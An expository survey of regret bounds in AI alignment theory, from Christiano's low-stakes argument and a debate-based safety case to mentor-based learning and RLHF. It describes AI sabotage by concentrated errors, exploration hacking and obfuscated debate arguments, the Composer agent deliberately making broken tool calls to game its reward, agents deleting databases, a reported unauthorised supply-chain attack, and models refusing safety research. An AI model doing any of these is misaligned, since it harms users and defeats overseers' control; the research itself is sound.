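With unlimited computing power, the problem is easy. Before each episode, developers run the agent in every possible environment. If a run is catastrophic, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. A competent agent soon learns to avoid catastrophes, so the number of restarts is limited. But the search time grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If the environment can send any of ten signals at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years.

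Christiano's practical substitute was an adversary, a second AI that learns to construct situations in which the agent fails. Developers give the adversary a fixed number of attempts before each real episode, and go ahead once none of those attempts makes the agent fail. The agent's safety is therefore limited by how well the adversary finds failures, and Christiano thought the method wouldn't work on its own.

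The requirement for an oracle is also hard to meet. A person could serve as the oracle for a weak system, but a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge. Christiano proposed using a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system being trained. The oracle also has to judge the agent's decisions and not just the outcome. If it judged only outcomes, no policy could count as safe, because an environment that can do anything can produce a terrible outcome whatever the agent does.

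Two later forum posts, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, study bandit learning with catastrophes. An action's payoff is its reward minus 1/τ times its probability of catastrophe, where τ is the risk tolerance and might be as small as 10⁻²⁰. Payoffs then range so widely that ordinary regret bounds are useless, as they were for Hedge with a large penalty for disasters. The posts avoid this problem by capping the penalty and concentrating the learner's tests where catastrophes are likely.

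In one post, the learner can test actions harmlessly, perhaps in a simulation, before choosing one to use. A standard algorithm needs a number of tests roughly proportional to 1/τ². The post's method tests each action in situations where the learner guesses the action would cause a catastrophe. If the guess never understates a situation's share of the risk by more than a factor of a, the number of tests depends on a but not on τ. With rewards up to 1, an error tolerance of 0.1, a = 10 and τ = one in a million, the formulas imply that the post's method needs about seven billion times fewer tests. A commenter thought the standard algorithm needs a number of tests proportional to 1/τ instead, which would make the advantage much smaller.

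In the other post, an opponent chooses the rewards and risks while the system is in use. At each step the learner either takes its chosen action and earns the payoff without observing anything, or forgoes the payoff to check the action's reward and risk. The regret and the number of checks are both of order T^(5/6) and do not depend on τ. Over a million steps, each is about 100,000, ignoring constants.

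The post assumes that at least one action carries no risk, so the best action's total payoff can't be negative. The expected number of catastrophes is therefore at most τ × (T + regret). With τ = 10⁻²⁰ and a million steps, this is around 10⁻¹⁴, so a regret bound can rule out disasters for practical purposes. However, the learner must start with estimates of how often it needs to check each action. None of these estimates can be too low, and their total can't be far too high. According to the post, they would be very difficult to get.

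### A safety case that tolerates errors

The low-stakes argument has since become part of a proposed safety case, an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre.

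Developers train the agent through debate, in which one AI argues for an answer, another challenges the argument, and a judge decides the reward. The debates continue during deployment. They cover every action the agent takes, and developers retrain it every k steps. The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
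3. Online training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a continuous version of the argument could use a regret bound of

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The added term is the loss from mistakes that debate doesn't correct. With a million decisions and ρ equal to a millionth of the total value, it comes to ε′, so a 1% error rate could lose 1% of that value. As the run gets longer, the first term shrinks per decision, but the added term stays the same.

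For the fourth claim, they define Z as the smallest number of bad actions needed for effective sabotage. Developers must then show that the agent can't take Z bad actions before the next reset. A low average error rate isn't enough to show this. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, ε is 0.001 and Z is 50. The agent then makes up to ten errors a run on average, and if the errors were independent, a run with 50 would practically never happen. But an agent that made 50 errors in one run out of five and none in the others would have the same average.

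Christiano's predictor exploited an average in the same way, by saving its mistakes for the important questions. UK AISI acknowledges in its agenda that standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, while a sufficiently advanced AI might choose where to make them. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for an agent to spread sabotage over several runs, but the agent can still concentrate its errors in a single run. The safety case therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run as well as on the average.

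Buhl and colleagues also need a way to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They don't know how to do this yet, and conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques". They also need a form of debate that a dishonest AI can't win with an obfuscated argument, meaning an argument whose flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation.

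*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) makes progress on obfuscated arguments by studying a debate in which a prover breaks an answer into smaller claims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. An honest prover can always win if it can find a stable breakdown into solvable parts, meaning one where small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. The method doesn't help with answers that have no such breakdown, and Buhl and colleagues worry that judgements of research taste may be hard to defend step by step.

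The error rate may also rise as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models, acting as coding assistants inside an AI lab, for the kind of sabotage the safety case is meant to prevent. They found no confirmed cases, although two Claude models often refused to do safety research. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but such tests could easily miss an agent that sabotages research only rarely or behaves well when it suspects a test.

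*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for neglecting established practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system once it exists. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most because it includes the design of the data centre and retraining during use.

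### Are today's agents low-stakes?

Some deployed systems come close to Christiano's setting. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. A bad suggestion usually just distracts the programmer for a moment. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. That makes k about 25 to 33 million decisions.

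Even here, the bound of order ρk√T is far too loose. With k at 33 million, it is about 87 times the largest possible loss over a year, ignoring constants, and it would take more than 7,000 years to become informative. After one year, the batching bound, ρ√(kT), is about 1.5% of the largest possible loss. According to the same post, most other providers release new models only every few months.

Cursor also retrains Composer, a coding agent, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Composer learned to exploit errors in its reward. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so it deliberately made broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalised for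 code it didn't write. The developers noticed both problems and corrected the reward. This supports Christiano's view that retraining can fix such failures when the stakes are low and that the hard part is the objective. Overseers would find it harder to notice a model exploiting errors they couldn't recognise.

Fast retraining doesn't help if one action can do serious damage. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a Cursor agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Five hours is 2,000 times as long. In October 2026, UK AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on software that other people's systems rely on (a supply-chain attack).

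Most actions are much less consequential. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents running on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Claude classified each action in isolation, so the study couldn't show how harmless steps might combine into a harmful sequence.

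We can't conclude from these figures that the agents are low-stakes, because ρ depends on the worst decision an agent could make, not a typical one. About 8,000 of the actions appeared irreversible. Many may have been as trivial as Anthropic's example, sending an email to a customer, but one deleted database among them could matter more than all the rest.

Developers and users can lower ρ by limiting what an agent can do, as the sealed data centre does, or by making its mistakes reversible. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season, destroying months of work. Restoring from a recent backup might limit such a loss to a few hours of work.

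## Regret bounds for permanent mistakes

The low-stakes setting assumes that no mistake is permanent. Other alignment theorists allow permanent mistakes and still seek a regret bound, so the learner needs some way to find out what is dangerous without trying it. In most of this work, the learner does this by asking a mentor.

### Alignment as a regret bound

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, published a research agenda centred on regret. Kosoy argued that a formal proof that an AI is aligned would take the form of a regret bound. If the reward measures what people want, low regret means that the AI does nearly as well for them as it would have done with full knowledge of its environment. Kosoy had in mind AIs that have to learn what people want while they act, as the claim would be trivial for an AI that was given the right reward.

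Kosoy wanted proofs because people might get only one attempt with a very powerful AI, which would leave little chance to test assumptions by experiment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's update of the agenda, compares such proofs with those in cryptography. A security proof reduces the question of whether a system is secure to whether the proof's assumptions hold, and these can still fail, for example if somebody uses their birthday as a password.

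The agenda concerns a single run without resets, and it treats many of the failures people fear from AI as traps. An AI might destroy itself, modify its own code badly or corrupt the person who supplies its reward, and it may be unable to recover from any of these. A regret bound that held in environments with traps would limit the probability of all of them. Suppose a run lasts a million steps, each with a payoff between 0 and 1, and entering a trap loses 500,000 of the total reward. If the expected regret against the best policy is at most 10,000, the probability of entering the trap is at most about 2%.

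### Acting or handing over

In delegative reinforcement learning, the learner decides at every step whether to act or to let a mentor choose the action. Faced with two buttons, one of them a trap, it would let the mentor press. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this setting in 2019, on three conditions:

- The true environment is one of a finite number of MDPs, each with a finite number of states.
- The mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
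- In every state, the mentor takes an optimal action with at least some fixed probability ε.

The learner's average regret against the best policy then goes to zero as its discount factor approaches 1 and rewards in the distant future count for more. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for a learner that uses human help to avoid traps.

The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy's learner takes an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor take it there. If ε is 0.1, then after 44 handovers in one state, the chance that the mentor has never taken an optimal action there is below 1%. All the actions the learner has seen are safe, so it can work out which of them is best. A mentor who acts at random but avoids every trap could therefore teach the learner enough to do far better than the mentor.

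The theorem is hard to apply to large problems. The regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, and a robot with only 20 on-off sensors has more than a million. The learner also has to update a probability for every hypothesis, which is practical only if there are few of them. And the mentor must be ready to act at any step. Kosoy considered grouping steps into longer intervals, but the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the interval, reaching 59,049 for three actions and ten steps.

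### Taylor's objection

The mentor's knowledge has to come from somewhere. Children learn about dangers from their parents, and evolution supplied some knowledge before that, but humanity as a whole had no mentor. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that the environment has been forgiving, because a single person or small group could rarely ruin the future for everyone. Human history has therefore been a little like episodic learning, with each life as an episode. Kosoy added that this gave no reason for optimism about AI. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, disputed the explanation, and the two went on to argue about whether regret is the right standard.

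Taylor thought that people avoid traps mainly by thinking. Nobody is born knowing that CFCs, once common in refrigerators, destroy the ozone layer, or could discover it alone in a lifetime. Nobody can test theories of nuclear deterrence by starting wars. An algorithm that must eventually do well in every environment may have to run tests like these. For example, if an agent that uses Thompson sampling gives a 5% probability to nuclear war being good, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technology, the agent has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it picks a hypothesis.

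Taylor concluded that asymptotic optimality can apply to bounded tasks but not to steering a civilization. In the two-button problem, Taylor would keep both environments in the prior, maximize expected utility and give up a separate guarantee for each environment. Learning theory might help people choose the prior, but Taylor didn't expect it to produce an algorithm people would be happy to trust with big decisions.

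Kosoy replied that "learning" means only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start. The agent can do any amount of reasoning, and it doesn't have to test ideas it already knows are bad. Kosoy considered CFCs weak evidence for Taylor's view because governments acted after some of the damage was apparent, and that approach doesn't work for a risk that people must handle correctly the first time. Kosoy's guarantee also concerns agents that care about an ever longer future, not agents that become optimal late in life, when they may have already lost most of what was at stake.

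Kosoy's main argument was that intelligence works across environments. Evolution selected humans for survival in prehistoric conditions, yet they landed on the moon. An agent that maximizes expected utility under a prior does well on average over many possible worlds, but that doesn't explain why it would do well in this one. It may also be too cautious to learn. If it thinks that lifting its left arm could plausibly send it to hell, it never lifts the arm, so it never finds out otherwise. The scientists who first experimented with electricity and chemical reactions arguably knew too little to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress.

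Taylor answered that human priors suit our world because evolution selected, from many priors, the ones that worked. Kosoy then proposed a prior that favours environments in which an agent can learn despite some mistakes. Taylor called this a hack because it assumes good luck in general, whereas people have specific reasons to expect some things to be safe and others not. Taylor compared it to assuming that things will end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity.

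Kosoy also pointed out that whether an action is a trap depends on how a theorist describes the uncertainty. If the theorist describes two possible environments that differ in which button is good, any learner has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of them. If the theorist instead describes a single environment where a fair coin decides which button is good, even the best policy earns only T/2 on average, so a learner that presses either button has no expected regret, even though its chances are the same as in the first description.

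Taylor has the stronger case for decisions that nobody can repeat. Without a mentor, an agent can still maximize expected utility by pressing the button that is more likely to be right, even though no useful regret bound exists. But this choice is only as good as the prior, so Kosoy has good reason to want a guarantee for the actual environment. Taylor's alternative is also hard to compute. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when there are traps, even approximating the best policy for a prior is NP-hard, including for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. It attributes the difficulty with traps to how theorists define their guarantees, not to the agent, which brings it somewhat closer to Taylor's position.

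Some environments would still be hard to learn even if traps were ruled out. Kosoy's example is a terminal that gives a reward only for the right password and lets the learner retry after each wrong one. A password of 20 binary digits takes only about 20 bits to describe and about 20 steps to enter, but a learner that has to guess it needs about 500,000 attempts on average, or about ten million steps. Kosoy had hoped for regret bounds that depend only on how complicated the environment is and how long it takes to move around in it, but this example shows that such bounds can't hold in general.

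### Worlds larger than the learner's models

Kosoy's 2019 theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's hypotheses include the true environment. This is unlikely for an agent in the real world, because its hypotheses have to be simple enough for it to compute with, and the world contains the agent itself and often others like it. For example, if Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ends.

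*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related difficulty, the grain of truth problem. Two agents each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. If a strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class falls outside it, as it may, at least one agent's assumption is false. An earlier solution gives all the agents access to the same idealised oracle, which in effect requires somebody to coordinate their designs.

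Hedge doesn't need realizability, since its regret bound against the best fixed action holds however the payoffs are produced. In reinforcement learning, guarantees of that kind usually require an impractical amount of data. Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, keeps the assumption that one hypothesis is true but lets each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. For example, a robot's map might divide the floor into squares without specifying where in a square the robot is.

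Formally, a hypothesis h assigns to each action a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. An opponent can choose any distribution in the set, and a different one each round. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied this to slot machines and defined regret against the best worst-case value:

v(a) = min over P in h(a) of the expected payoff of action a under P

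Regret = T × max over a of v(a) − the learner's expected total payoff

Suppose the true hypothesis is that machine A pays out between 40% and 70% of the time, and machine B between 50% and 55%. The worst-case values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the comparator earns 0.5 per round. A learner who always plays B has no regret. If A actually pays 70% of the time and B 50%, that learner misses out on 0.2 per round, but this kind of regret doesn't count the loss. The bound guarantees a minimum level of performance without requiring the learner to take every opportunity. In return, the true hypothesis can leave much of the environment unspecified, and the learner can't reduce its regret by making the comparator do worse, as it could with external regret.

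The best possible regret for Kosoy's imprecise bandits is of order √T on a class of problems that includes ordinary linear bandits. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy generalized the theory, under the name robust bandits, to a broad range of decision problems, including some with states. Their upper and lower bounds don't match, but the bounds determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow like a power of T with an exponent below 1. Neither work provided a learner guaranteed to run in reasonable time.

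Kosoy and Pathak found a learner for a special case in which linear equations connect each action to the average outcomes it allows. A simple version of their learner keeps a set of outcomes it treats as possible, which starts small. It picks the action with the best worst case over this set, repeats it for n rounds and averages the results. If the average falls outside the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it. A small set leaves out many bad possibilities, so the learner starts out optimistic and becomes more cautious only when the opponent does something new. Its regret over T rounds is of order n + T/√n. The best choice of n brings this down to about T^(2/3), and a refined version of the learner achieves √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard.

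These bandit results address realizability but not permanent mistakes, because the learner can choose any machine in every round. Kosoy and Pathak describe their work as a small step towards the efficient learners that alignment may require.

### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proved that an asymptotically optimal agent eventually destroys or incapacitates itself. They then designed Mentee, an agent whose hypothesis class includes every computable environment but which leaves all exploration to a mentor. Whenever Mentee acts for itself, it maximizes expected reward given its current beliefs.

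Mentee is more likely to hand control to the mentor when it expects to learn more from watching. It measures this by calculating how much its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy would change if the mentor acted for one step, two steps and so on. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can only learn a limited amount. Its probability of handing over therefore can't stay above any fixed level forever, because it would keep learning and eventually exceed that limit.

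Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over goes to zero, and that in the long run Mentee's expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same point. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee does not account for any harm Mentee has already done to its prospects. Cohen and colleagues show that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety overall. A mistaken generalization could still lead Mentee into disaster while it is trying to earn reward.

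They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and about a fifth contained traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. The experiment shows that an agent can learn more from a safe mentor than the mentor's own performance would suggest, although real mentors rarely know where all the traps are.

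### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues replaced the prior with an assumption about similar situations. In their model, the learner sees an input in each round, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through the whole run. They define regret as the difference between the mentor's product and the learner's:

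Regret = Π μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Π μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Here xₜ is the input, m(xₜ) the mentor's action and yₜ the learner's.

Sublinear regret would be too weak a goal. A learner with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each round has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is about one in 22,000. To survive them with 99% probability, it has to keep its average risk to about one in a million per round. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. This is possible even though risk adds up during a run, because a designer who plans a longer run can make the learner more careful from the start, so that its total risk is smaller than over a short run.

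In practice, nobody observes the probability of a catastrophe, only whether one happened. The learner must therefore rely on the mentor's answers and have some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that if two inputs x and x′ are close, taking the mentor's action for x′ on input x is almost as safe as taking the mentor's action for x.

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

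For example, a doctor's decision about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is probably also right for a 3.1-millimetre spot. But if the danger jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, the designer needs a distance measure that puts the two spots far apart.

Even with this assumption, a learner that rarely asks can fail almost completely. The proof divides the possible inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in another. Suppose L is 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and only 1,000 questions. The learner has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It therefore takes the risky action around 450,000 times. The risk each time averages only about 1 in 40,000,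 but the learner's chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive. As the run gets longer, the worst-case regret of any learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds goes to 1, the highest possible value.

The learner can do much better if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is learnable in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are harmless. For instance, the mentor might treat every patient whose test result is above some unknown cutoff. If an opponent can choose every test result exactly, it can keep picking values near the cutoff and cause mistakes forever. But the learner can succeed if the results come from a spread-out distribution, because few of them fall close to the cutoff.

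Plaut and colleagues' algorithm runs Hedge on the policies in the class and asks the mentor for help in two cases. It asks at random in a small share of rounds to find out which policies agree with the mentor. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor recommended the action the algorithm is about to take. Hedge limits how often the algorithm departs from the mentor's action, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each departure can be.

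Suppose each input is a single number and the run lasts a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks at random in 10% of rounds and makes about 100 mistakes. The distance rule limits the risk from each mistake to 0.0001, so the total risk is about 0.01. If each input consists of n numbers and the run lasts T rounds, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

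The bound gets much worse as n grows. With ten numbers per input, the learner asks in about 72% of the million rounds, and the regret bound is about 0.52. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. The theorem shows that subconstant regret is possible in principle, but it gives little assurance about a system whose inputs are images or text.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to MDPs with rewards, infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so if the agent enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, its regret grows with every later step.

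The proof treats departing from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. If the total probability of departing during a run of T steps is at most R, the expected regret is at most about R × T, because the agent can lose at most one point per step after departing. This regret is sublinear if R goes to zero as T grows, so an algorithm with subconstant regret in the catastrophe model has sublinear regret in the MDP without any changes.

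The final bounds on both regret and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million steps, each bound is about 32,000 when one number describes the state and 534,000 when ten do, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Kosoy's bound doesn't depend on n in this way because a learner with a finite number of states can eventually ask about each one. Kosoy's learner can also approach the best possible policy, while this learner is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor.

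### Knowing when to ask

The algorithm has to measure perfectly how far each input is from earlier ones. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports an experiment showing how hard it can be to recognise an unfamiliar situation. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept going right. It could have asked for help, but several sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level.

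Two simple rules did better. Under one, the agent asked for help when it had no strongly preferred action. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was likely to get help if it took too long. Plaut notes that the second rule works only because running past the coin does no harm, and help would come too late if pursuing the wrong goal were dangerous.

Recognizing when to stop may be easier for language models. Plaut and colleagues tested 12 models on 144 tasks involving tools and instructed them to quit when they couldn't rule out harm. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment couldn't show whether the option to quit caused these changes or any reminder about safety would have worked as well.

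A learner without a mentor can still decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Liaw and Plaut study an agent that either follows a policy it has already learned or abstains and receives no reward. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent can therefore try the policy in slightly unfamiliar situations, where the possible loss is small, and abstain in very unfamiliar ones. Its regret is sublinear if the situations are independent draws from one distribution. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent cannot safely try the policy in any of them, and sublinear regret is impossible.

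### When the mentor is wrong

A regret bound relative to a mentor is reassuring only if the mentor is safe. Suppose the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds is about 0.00005, so no learner's regret can exceed that, even if the learner causes a catastrophe immediately. Plaut and colleagues accept this and argue that if no mentor is almost always safe, people should perhaps avoid the application.

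Kosoy's theorem is more sensitive to the mentor's mistakes, because the learner treats every action it has seen the mentor take as safe. If the mentor once enters a trap that the learner survives, the learner may later repeat the mentor's action. Kosoy planned to allow for a mentor with a small error rate by limiting how far the learner may depart from the mentor's usual behaviour.

A competent mentor may also fail to understand what the AI is doing. Taylor pointed out that someone who acts sensibly alone may not do so after an AI has changed the situation, for example if the AI is partway through building a nuclear reactor and the mentor doesn't know how reactors work. Kosoy proposed that the mentor keep a diary of the reasons for each action, so that the AI learns to do the same. The mentor would never build a reactor without first seeing an explanation, so the AI wouldn't either. The proposal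 had no formal analysis, and it works only if the AI's explanations are honest and the mentor can follow them.

Cohen and colleagues considered letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead. They think this is better than Mentee if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But a mentor might never carry out some complicated and dangerous plan because it is too unfamiliar, yet approve the same plan if an AI proposed it. An agent that explores only by letting the mentor act avoids this problem during exploration, but it can still come up with such a plan when pursuing reward.

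All these methods also depend on the agent asking for help when it should. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, and says the approach is meant for training an aligned agent, not for catching a misaligned one after release. Plaut suggests making the agent uncertain about its own objective so that it has a reason to ask.

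## Regret when the true reward is unknown

Most regret bounds measure regret using a reward that the learner observes. People usually can't supply such a reward for what they want an AI to do. They can say which of two answers they prefer, but they can't score an outcome exactly. The learner has to infer the intended reward from their judgments, so it can have low regret under the inferred reward and high regret under the intended one. Christiano's low-stakes argument does not solve this problem, because it assumes that developers have found a good objective.

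### A reward the learner can't check

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, defined regret for this case. Let R(s) be the intended reward in state s. The learner may observe a different reward, but its regret over T steps depends only on R:

Regret = max over policies π of E[Σ R(sₜ) under π] − E[Σ R(sₜ) under the learner's policy]

One example is an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Its regret was high when measured by the intended reward.

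Without further assumptions, no learner can keep this regret low. Suppose a house robot observes a reward of 1 whenever it stands in the shower and 0 whenever it bakes cakes. Its sensor either works correctly or swaps the two rewards. The robot receives the same data in both cases, so its regret is at least T/2 in one of them, as in the two-button problem. Here the robot can switch between activities freely, but switching doesn't reveal whether the sensor works.

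Milder errors can cause nearly as much regret. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which the agent can move freely and at most two states give false reward readings. Even an agent that maximizes expected intended reward under its prior can have a regret of 0.99 per step if the false readings could be in any of 100 states.

The agent does better if it can learn about a state's reward without being in that state, for example from stories or from a supervisor's evaluations. If at most two places give false readings and the agent can check each state from five places, a majority vote always gives the state's true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that regret is then sublinear, provided the agent can reach any state from any other. This works for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, but not for a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere.

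### Learning from comparisons

Theorists had already studied learners that never see a numerical reward. In a dueling bandit, which Yue and colleagues analysed in 2012, the learner picks two options in each round and finds out only which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the many versions of this problem.

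Regret is usually still defined in terms of the rewards, even when they are hidden from the learner. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Average regret is the best option's reward minus the average reward of the two options the learner picked, and weak regret is the best option's reward minus the higher of those two rewards. If a website shows a user two films worth 0.9 and 0.5, and no film is worth more than 0.9, the average regret is 0.2 and the weak regret is zero.

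To connect choices with rewards, theorists usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Under this model, people choose the film worth 0.9 about 60% of the time. A learner that observes this rate can infer the difference between the two rewards, about 0.4, but not the rewards themselves, because adding the same amount to both would not change how often people choose each film.

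Some versions do without hidden rewards, and then the comparator is harder to choose. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other more than half the time. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) notes that much of the literature measures regret against this option. But B wins 72% of its contests on average and A only 51%, so B is the Borda winner. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the two winners would always be the same. (A Condorcet winner may not exist at all, since A can beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.)

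In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) let an opponent change the preferences in every round. With K options and T rounds, the best possible regret against the Borda winner is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten options and a million rounds, this expression is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for the √(TK) rate of an ordinary bandit.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same kind of data to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes earlier work that extended dueling bandits to choices that depend on a context, which for a language model is the prompt. When the reward is a linear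 function of d features, algorithms can achieve regret of order d√T, so regret need not grow faster with T when learning from comparisons than when learning from numerical rewards.

### What the proofs assume

These results typically depend on four assumptions:

- One fixed reward determines everybody's choices.
- The learner knows how differences in reward translate into choice probabilities.
- Given the two options, a person's choice doesn't depend on what happened earlier. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) states this as part of its model.
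- The true reward is among the functions the learner considers.

Without a fixed reward, there may be no best policy to measure regret against. The proofs rely most on the third assumption, because it makes every comparison new evidence about the same quantity. This assumption also excludes cases where the AI influences its evaluators. A mistake about choice probabilities is often less serious. If the only error is that people are more decisive than the learner's model predicts, the learner will exaggerate the differences between options but still rank them correctly.

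Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, relax the assumption that all feedback reflects one objective. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's behaviour with that of a reference policy. The sources may be people or reward models, and each one's choice probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over the run. Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order

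√(K/M) + ω

and prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from constants and logarithms. With a million episodes, four sources and ω = 100, this is about 600. A learner that pools the choices as if they were all unbiased can have a regret of order ω√K, or 100,000.

Adding sources reduces only the first term. If every source is off by one percentage point in every episode, ω reaches 10,000 after a million episodes and keeps growing in proportion to K. Worst-case regret is then linear in K, no matter how many sources the developers add.

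### How the measure changes the result

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The trained model gives response a with probability proportional to π₀(a)e^(ηR̂(a)), where π₀(a) is the original model's probability, R̂(a) is the learned reward, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. In the simplest online version, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the current model's responses, refit the reward model, and update the current model. This method is greedy and, unlike UCB1, has no bonus for uncertainty.

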